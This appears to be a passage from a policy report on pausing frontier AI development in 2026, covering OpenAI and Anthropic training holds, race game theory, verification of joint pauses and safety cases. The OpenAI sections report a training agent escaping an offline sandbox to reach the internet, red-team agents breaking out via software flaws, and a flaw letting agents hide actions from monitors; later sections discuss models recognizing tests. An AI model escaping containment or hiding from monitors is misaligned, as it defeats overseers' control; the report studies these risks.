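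The warning about revenue is credible. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's sales in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that earns its money this way can withstand delaying one model by a few weeks, but a six-month delay would leave it with almost nothing new to sell.

### OpenAI in September

OpenAI stopped training again about three weeks after restarting its largest run. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. The restart confirms that the two halts were separate, though they may have overlapped slightly, because a few smaller experimental runs were still on hold from the first halt at the beginning of September.

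This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools. It also stopped evaluating them and using them internally, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

The trigger was an agent that got online from a training environment that was meant to be offline. It sent at least 20 harmless questions to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected it to, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only the month before.

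The escaped agent is a more likely cause of the pause than another disclosure that press reports also connected with it. On September 25, OpenAI revealed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and it announced the pause a few hours later. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that, according to OpenAI, training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. This puts the start of the pause around September 20, several days before the disclosure. The disclosure may have affected when OpenAI told the public about the pause.

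OpenAI used the 11 days to attack its own defenses. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

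When OpenAI paused training, it promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, wondered whether the company would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". "Band-Aid" would be unfair, because OpenAI went well beyond fixing one gap and searched for other weaknesses. But nobody outside the company had to agree that the work was finished. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The day before that article appeared, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the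 vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. This is the closest thing in 2026 to skipping a run for safety reasons, though the company abandoned the run partway through rather than before it started. OpenAI also expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### Anthropic's next pretraining run

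Of these holds, only Anthropic's delay in November concerned pretraining. The September halt prompted nothing similar at that stage. After the first two pauses became public, the pseudonymous commentator Roon asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before agents got out of control, and Anthropic says it did so. According to Amodei, the company decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

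UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that during the delay of at least six weeks, Anthropic has put more people on safety and monitoring, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That total doesn't separate minor problems, such as an outdated library on a test machine, from serious ones, such as a flaw that would let someone steal a model. Pretraining will begin only once the company is satisfied with its progress on safety.

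The October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, to protect its weights from theft. This is probably the same delay. If so, investors could read about the security part of the explanation weeks before Amodei's essay presented the delay as part of a plan to slow down the frontier.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was meaningful, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its time and chips on their later training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, somebody inside would probably blow the whistle. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This answers the suspicion better,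 because moving researchers slows capabilities work that a pretraining delay doesn't affect.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of it. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the hold delays Anthropic's overall progress by only a few days.

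The direct expense is also limited. At Epoch AI's rate of 8.5 billion dollars a year, six weeks of a one-gigawatt data center costs about 1 billion dollars, and Anthropic would lose all of it only if the chips stood idle. Investors didn't seem alarmed. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, especially less than two weeks after a company goes public, but the rise is some evidence that shareholders won't always punish a company for waiting.

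### Holding back a release

Both companies also held back finished or nearly finished models in 2026, and news reports often described these decisions in the same terms as the training pauses. On August 7, the day it concluded that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the model's development and release. Earlier that week, members of its technical staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

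OpenAI lifted its hold on training before its hold on release. It restarted the large run for future versions of Astra while customers were still waiting for the original. A month later, the two kinds of hold again covered different periods. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, during its second training pause, and resumed training three days later.

To prepare Astra for release, OpenAI worked mainly on reducing misuse by customers. In the company's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. These measures don't address the problem that led to the September pause, which was an agent misbehaving inside the company during training.

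Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This limits how much its staff can use the model to build the next one, so it can slow research in a way that a delayed public release does not. UNN reports that the company has also recently suspended public releases of new frontier models.

In its best-known act of restraint, Anthropic also held back a release rather than a training run. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

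### What the companies had promised

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause, but withdrew it before ever pausing. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections than the last, and committed to pause if its protections fell behind what its models required.

Anthropic had begun to loosen its wording well before it dropped that commitment. In 2023 it had also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4.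 This was true, but the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning that a model was approaching those thresholds.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the February 2026 rewrite. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the promise was meaningless if competitors kept going, according to the news site Coinlive. The remaining commitment is much more general. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This sets no limit on any particular run, because a company could train one disastrous model while sincerely believing that safe AI is possible in principle.

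Anthropic has nevertheless held back training twice since February, both times on its own. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not pace the frontier alone and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The six-week delay doesn't prove him wrong, because it is short and the sacrifice so far looks modest. But it shows that a company can drop a promise to pause and still pause when it thinks it should. A company could just as easily make such a promise and then not pause, which is the problem with relying on its judgment.

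OpenAI arguably kept its written promise to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it stopped a significant number of Astra training jobs and tests but let others continue under its strictest controls. Read literally, "halt further development" should have covered them all. OpenAI can answer that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified the controls for the work that continued. Both points are fair, but they also show how quickly a company can satisfy a requirement to "specify" something. OpenAI says the RL pause put into practice a broader commitment to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

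This kind of flexibility is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most of the companies could have scored much higher using existing practices, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would have scored 54%.

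Stelling and colleagues think a framework should be a set of if-then rules. If a measure of risk passes a stated level, the company's protections must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and it was unclear who had the final say or could veto decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, and if everyone does that, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

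The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. They also predate Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy, so its 34% is the score for the earlier version, which still contained the promise to pause.

Vague wording also makes a company's commitments harder to enforce by law. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, a violation would be hard to prove. Even if the fine were certain, $1 million would be trivial compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model.

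Outside observers drew different conclusions from the first pauses. Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy center at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Adler's criticism is more useful. The pauses did lead to real engineering work, and the September search alone turned up flaws that OpenAI would otherwise have left in place, but nobody outside the companies could have predicted when a pause would begin or how long it would last.

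### Size and price played little part

Security incidents set off three of the five holds: OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic's RL pause and OpenAI's halt in September. A test result contributed to the hold on OpenAI's largest run, and a general wish for higher standards led to Anthropic's delay. None of the five holds happened because a planned run had reached a price or amount of computing fixed in advance.

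The Critical threshold is the only trigger that a company had written down beforehand, and it describes what a model can do. OpenAI used evidence from Astra to hold back a run meant to improve on that model. A company could likewise treat a dangerous result from its current model as a reason to delay a very large run for the next one.

Size did affect which work the companies held longest. OpenAI resumed ordinary RL after two weeks but kept its largest run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Anthropic is likewise delaying its next big pretraining run while smaller research continues. Both companies treated the biggest run as the easiest to postpone and the last to restart, much as advocates of stopping at one large run would recommend. But something other than size prompted them to stop, and for OpenAI it was a break-in at another company.

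## Can one company or country stop alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic held back runs in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, but only for weeks or at most a few months. A company that stops for longer gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic warned in June that if only one company stopped, the others would race ahead, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*.

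A pause could mean that one company stops whatever its rivals do, that one government stops all the companies in its country, or that the leading companies and countries stop together. People often argue against pausing in general by saying that stopping alone wouldn't work, but the third kind of pause doesn't require anyone to stop alone. Anthropic thinks a company that paused alone would achieve little, but wants the world to have the option of a joint pause. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants the United States to pause immediately on its own, but doesn't expect any country to keep that up for long unless others join. Most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

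### Why rivals keep going

The economist Li Gan, whose model of pauses appeared earlier, also gives payoffs for two rival countries that each choose whether to stop or continue (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). The payoff table also works for two companies. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A continues | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

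Surviving is worth 1, and controlling the technology is worth another 4. If both sides stop or both race, each expects half of that control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both stop, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and stopping costs 0.2. When both stop, each therefore gets

(1 − 0.1) × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

A does better by continuing, whether B stops (3.2 rather than 2.5) or continues (1.0 rather than 0.6). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1.0, though both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

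Gan made up these values for illustration, and the dilemma disappears if the risks are high enough. If a side racing alone faced a risk above 34%, it would no longer want to race once its rival had stopped. It would still race if it expected the rival to race, so each side would mainly need assurance that the other would stop. If two racers together faced a risk above about 53%, while one alone still faced 20%, a purely selfish country would do better to stop even if its rival continued. People who favor stopping alone often believe the danger is that high.

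### How long a lead lasts

A company or country that is ahead can stop for a while without falling behind. How long depends on the size of its lead and on how much its rival learns from it. A follower can copy the leader's published methods, train on its models' outputs or steal its secrets, but as it closes in, it has less left to copy. If a share s of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and its own research continues at a steady pace, Gan's formula comes to

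time to catch up = lead × ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ s

| Lead when the leader stops | Follower learns nothing from it | Half of progress comes from it | 80% comes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.4 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |

The leading American companies belong near the top of the table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, according to Epoch. A company in that position could lose its place within weeks if it stopped all its work. Holding one run is much less risky, because a six-week hold like Anthropic's probably sets the company back only a few days.

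Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are somewhat further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

ChinaTalk reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. That figure compares release dates, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk suggests adding two months to the gap.

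The 80% column is close to Gan's main case, in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up. But Gan took the one-year figure from a guess by the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the share of progress that would explain it. The follower will also catch up sooner than the table shows if its research speeds up.

### When one company slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competing companies to the takeoff model described earlier. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

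Suppose a company is deciding whether to take one more month. In Gan's model it accepts the delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. κ is the advantage of being a month earlier, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three companies, the total is

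3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

If one rule bound all three, they would accept the month for a reduction of just 0.25%, because none would fall behind the others.

| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
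| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The speed of the three-company race is an assumption because it follows from how strongly Gan chose to make the companies compete. The model is more informative about what happens when the number of companies changes or one of them holds back.

If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Stopping alone is therefore much less effective than a common rule, but it still reduces the risk considerably, contrary to the common claim that it is useless.

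The result also depends on the rivals slowing down in response. Gan finds that when one company in a race between equals shows a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times a company's other value, where N is the number of companies. That means 3 times for three companies and 15 times for five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

In the model, companies would also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real companies would keep some work private, and the work they published would help foreign rivals too.

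### When one country slows down

If a government slows all its companies at once, none of them falls behind the others by slowing down, but they still have foreign rivals. In *America First*, mtslive points out that the case for global coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States, and questions that assumption.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. It cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts. That advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but China closes about half of that gap by training on American models' outputs. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. They would also struggle to make up for their shortage of chips, since even a quarter of the American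 companies' compute would be four times theirs.

The AI Futures Project similarly expects an American slowdown to slow China, partly because there would be less worth stealing. This effect will weaken if American companies stop China from taking their technology. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have reduced the data others harvest from its models by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections hold, China will fall further behind, but it will also depend less on American progress.

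New chip rules may also lengthen the lead. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that since November 19 the United States has restricted the computing power that certain overseas data centers can rent to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, said that losing all such access could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Huawei's chips may fill part of the gap by 2027.

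Gan's paper on countries gives a striking estimate of how far a leader could slow down. The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research would therefore stay ahead with

0.5 × 0.131² ≈ 0.9%

At 0.5%, if the leader spent a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stayed ahead, its lead would shrink, leaving it less time to respond to a surprise.

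In this model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. Stopping alone looks almost as good because Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country gets through the takeoff safely. Without that assumption, even two years of joint restraint leaves a 79% risk, because the follower still has to get through its own takeoff.

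Slowing down late can be worse than not slowing down. The global risk rises from 80% to 97% when the leader caps its monthly risk, and to 87% when it makes its researchers use older models. Both policies slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

Some people who worry about China want the United States to extend its lead before any pause. IFP researchers argue in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. But a longer lead makes the country safer only if its government eventually gives up some of that lead to use the time.

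### Could anyone check a joint stop?

A joint stop removes the fear of falling behind, as long as each side can tell whether the other has stopped. Very large runs are a good place to start because they are hard to hide. The statistician Will Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A 100-billion-dollar cluster would draw about 2.6 gigawatts of power, and buying its chips would leave a long paper trail, because companies want to deduct expensive equipment from their taxes.

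Anthropic has said that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. This is compatible with Fithian's view because a giant data center is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is training a model or serving customers.

Researchers are looking for ways to tell from outside whether a chip is training an AI model, running one or doing unrelated work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses second-by-second recordings of the power an Nvidia H200 chip draws during each kind of work. The data include 930 ordinary recordings and 680 adversarial ones, which test whether someone could disguise the work. Such methods could let inspectors check what a chip is doing without reading the company's code.

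Chip-monitoring methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips can't stop someone from developing better algorithms in a secret data center and training with them there. A cheater could also spread a run across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those runs are far smaller than frontier runs, but the methods are improving quickly.

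Research is much harder to police than a large training run. Running a capable model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using such a model for forbidden research. This is a problem for a joint stop, because pausing one large run delays progress very little if the rest of the research continues.

More intrusive inspections could check more detailed rules, such as a ban on AI doing research by itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. But the inspectors would also see most of what each company wants to keep from its rivals, so either government might prefer no agreement to one on these terms.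 *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for countries that trust none of the monitoring. They would switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it, but everyone would then lose the use of existing models too.

### The hardwired pause

The "hardwired pause" report proposes a way to avoid this sacrifice. Its inference-only chips would run finished models efficiently but lack operations that training requires. Some could have a single approved model built into the circuits. Such chips exist, but few people want them while a better model comes out every few months, so a pause would make them a much better investment.

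The plan relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. The report assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused.

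Its boldest claim is that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer could repeat a 100,000-chip run in the same time with about 1,200 chips after four years and two chips after ten. Progress would probably slow, because researchers would have fewer chips to test ideas on. But even if efficiency rose by 50% a year, about 1,700 chips would be enough after ten years, and those would be much easier to hide than 100,000. At 20% a year, a cheater would still need around 16,000. A decade-long pause is plausible only if algorithmic progress slows dramatically or governments find nearly all of the old chips.

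The plan would also take years to start working, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace existing ones. Until then, governments would have to register the old chips and verify their use, with tools that Fithian says are still in development. The researchers accept that countries might lack a complete enough count of existing chips, and that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies. They suggest internationally run "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips openly.

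### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan's agreement between countries develops problems much sooner, because compute keeps growing while both sides pause. A country that cheats in the second year has more chips than it would have had in the first, so it needs less time to reach the capability level where both sides stopped. That leaves the other side less time to detect the cheating and restart its own program.

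Suppose a cheater needs w months to catch up and inspectors discover secret programs at an average rate of m a month. The chance that they discover this one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, both countries go back to racing and get 1.0 each. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This holds when the chance of discovery is at least 32%. As w shrinks, m has to rise, which makes inspections more expensive. Gan sets their cost at 27 × m for each country. An agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

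| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when its value falls to the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. It lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36 if inspections cost half as much, and never starts if they cost twice as much. A country that needs two months to restart its program can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit moves to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

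These dates depend on the invented payoffs, but the reason the agreement weakens does not. That reason also suggests that a hardwired pause might last longer than an ordinary one because the supply of training chips would stop growing, although better algorithms would still help a cheater.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend 5.2 on inspections, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

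Closely matched rivals have the most difficulty making the agreement work. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the agreement to work at Gan's main inspection price. OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce rivals, but they operate under the same government, which can send inspectors and punish cheating. No authority can do that to both the United States and China.

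*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, adds a reason to agree early. It takes the term "breakout time" from the nuclear deal with Iran, where it meant the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb. The more capable the models are when the pause begins, the more they can help a cheater build the next ones, and the less time everyone else has to react.

### What employees and governments have said

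The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the option of a joint slowdown. Their statement, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI could start improving too quickly for people to understand or control, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure". According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no lab was in a position to step back alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatures.

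Altman and Elon Musk also agreed when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but President Trump rejected the idea because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejected a pause that month, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. This is an argument against the United States pausing alone, but a poor one against a joint pause, which would require China's agreement. Bessent was also due to lead the American delegation in talks with China about AI, though according to one report the talks would not take place.

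China's government has likewise declined to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reports. The government may be less interested in the race than American officials assume. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. He described their goal as using AI throughout the economy, in fields such as manufacturing and health care. A pause that left existing models running would interfere relatively little with that goal. But Chinese observers have reasons to distrust American proposals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June appeal came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars.

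On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceXAI), and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of protection: controls that monitor their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

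Gan's model of competing companies suggests that audits alone would help only modestly. If all three companies in the model raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%. The model shows why companies might sign such an accord and keep racing, but it can't show how well the accord's audits would work.

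### Can the companies legally agree to stop?

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Under the "rule of reason", the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards work against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan would treat standards for safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is clear for a shared security test but much less clear for a joint decision to release nothing new for six months.

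If the government ordered the stop, the companies wouldn't need a deal with each other. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require them to slow down, with little preparation. A reader of the proposal on its blog objected that no existing law mentions training runs or limits on capabilities, and that the Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president use emergency economic powers to impose tariffs. The reader estimated that passing a new law and writing the rules to enforce it would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both can be right, because Congress can order a halt much faster than an agency can hire inspectors and write rules for checking compliance.

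## What would have to be shown before the run goes ahead?

Whoever orders a halt also has to decide what would end it. The review needs a test that the planned run could either pass or fail, because otherwise it would only delay every run or effectively ban them all.

In nuclear power and some other dangerous industries, operators make a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, that use can be narrow. The developer has to show that it can safely train this model, on this cluster and behind these defenses, until training next stops for tests, but not that the finished model will be safe to sell.

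In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities: developing new capabilities safely, measuring risk, and holding back. A company that can hold back but can't measure risk has no good way to tell when to start again.

### Evidence about a model that doesn't exist

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. They could do this for a bomb that nobody had ever set off because they knew the relevant physics well. Most of the remaining risk was probably that they had made a mistake. In general, if an argument puts the risk at r, but there is a chance f that the argument is wrong and the risk is really R, then

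overall risk = (1 − f) × r + f × R

Suppose a developer argues that a run carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the possible mistake. AI developers have a well-tested law for predicting a model's loss but nothing comparable for its abilities or motives, so the chance that their safety argument is wrong is much larger than it was for the physicists.

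Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a long safety argument. It grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. In the 2026 report's section on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that known flaws would do little harm, and that the company has considered the right threats.

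One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained these particular models, and an assessment of the models. Before a run, the company would have only a plan for the training, and no model to assess.

Anthropic states each of these supporting arguments less confidently than the conclusion, which is reasonable if they fail independently. If each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only once in 625 cases. But if all four depended on the models not detecting that they were being tested, one mistake could defeat them all, and the chance would be back to one in five. Anthropic lists among its argument's limitations that models might recognize tests without researchers noticing. It also warns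 that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. That caveat about a finished model becomes the central question when deciding whether to train a much larger one.

A developer can gather a good deal of evidence before the run. It can train a series of small models on the planned data and check whether each one's results predict the next one's. It can run dangerous-capability evaluations on its best existing model, and pay hackers to attack the cluster that will hold the new model. It can also tell existing models to attempt an escape or sabotage an experiment, and count how often the monitors catch them.

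A company needs many planted attempts to show that its monitors rarely miss one. If the monitors miss a share p of attempts, the chance that they catch all of n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%, the company needs them to catch all of about 300 planted attempts. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Even a perfect score is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a new model that hides its actions in ways the old one couldn't.

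### An example with checkpoints

Take the four-month, 6-billion-dollar run from earlier in the report, and suppose that it uses ten times as much compute as the company's previous model. The company's safety case makes four claims:

1. Until the first checkpoint, the new model will be no more capable than the previous one, which the company has tested for months.
2. Nobody who is likely to try can steal the weights, including those of the partly trained model.
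3. If the model tries to escape or sabotage its training, monitors will detect this and stop the run within minutes.
4. Someone who doesn't report to the head of the project can stop the run and keep it stopped.

The company can test the last three claims before training begins. It can't do that with the claim about capability, so it trains a little and looks. Since abilities tend to follow the ratio by which compute grows, the checkpoints should come at equal ratios rather than equal intervals. With steps of about 1.8 times, the schedule looks like this:

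| Checkpoint | Day of training | Compute relative to the previous model | Days of training since the last stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Second | 21 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Third | 38 | 3.2 | 17 |
| Fourth | 67 | 5.6 | 29 |
| End of run | 120 | 10 | 53 |

With monthly checks, the company would not test the model until it had used 2.5 times its predecessor's compute. If better algorithms have tripled the value of compute since the previous model, the new one catches up sooner, around day 4, and the first stop should come then.

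A partly trained model would do badly on most tests even if it had dangerous potential, because it has had no reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, testers would therefore copy the model, give the copy a short round of reinforcement learning and some tools, and test it. They would also leave a wide margin for the capabilities a full round could add, since reinforcement learning accounted for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

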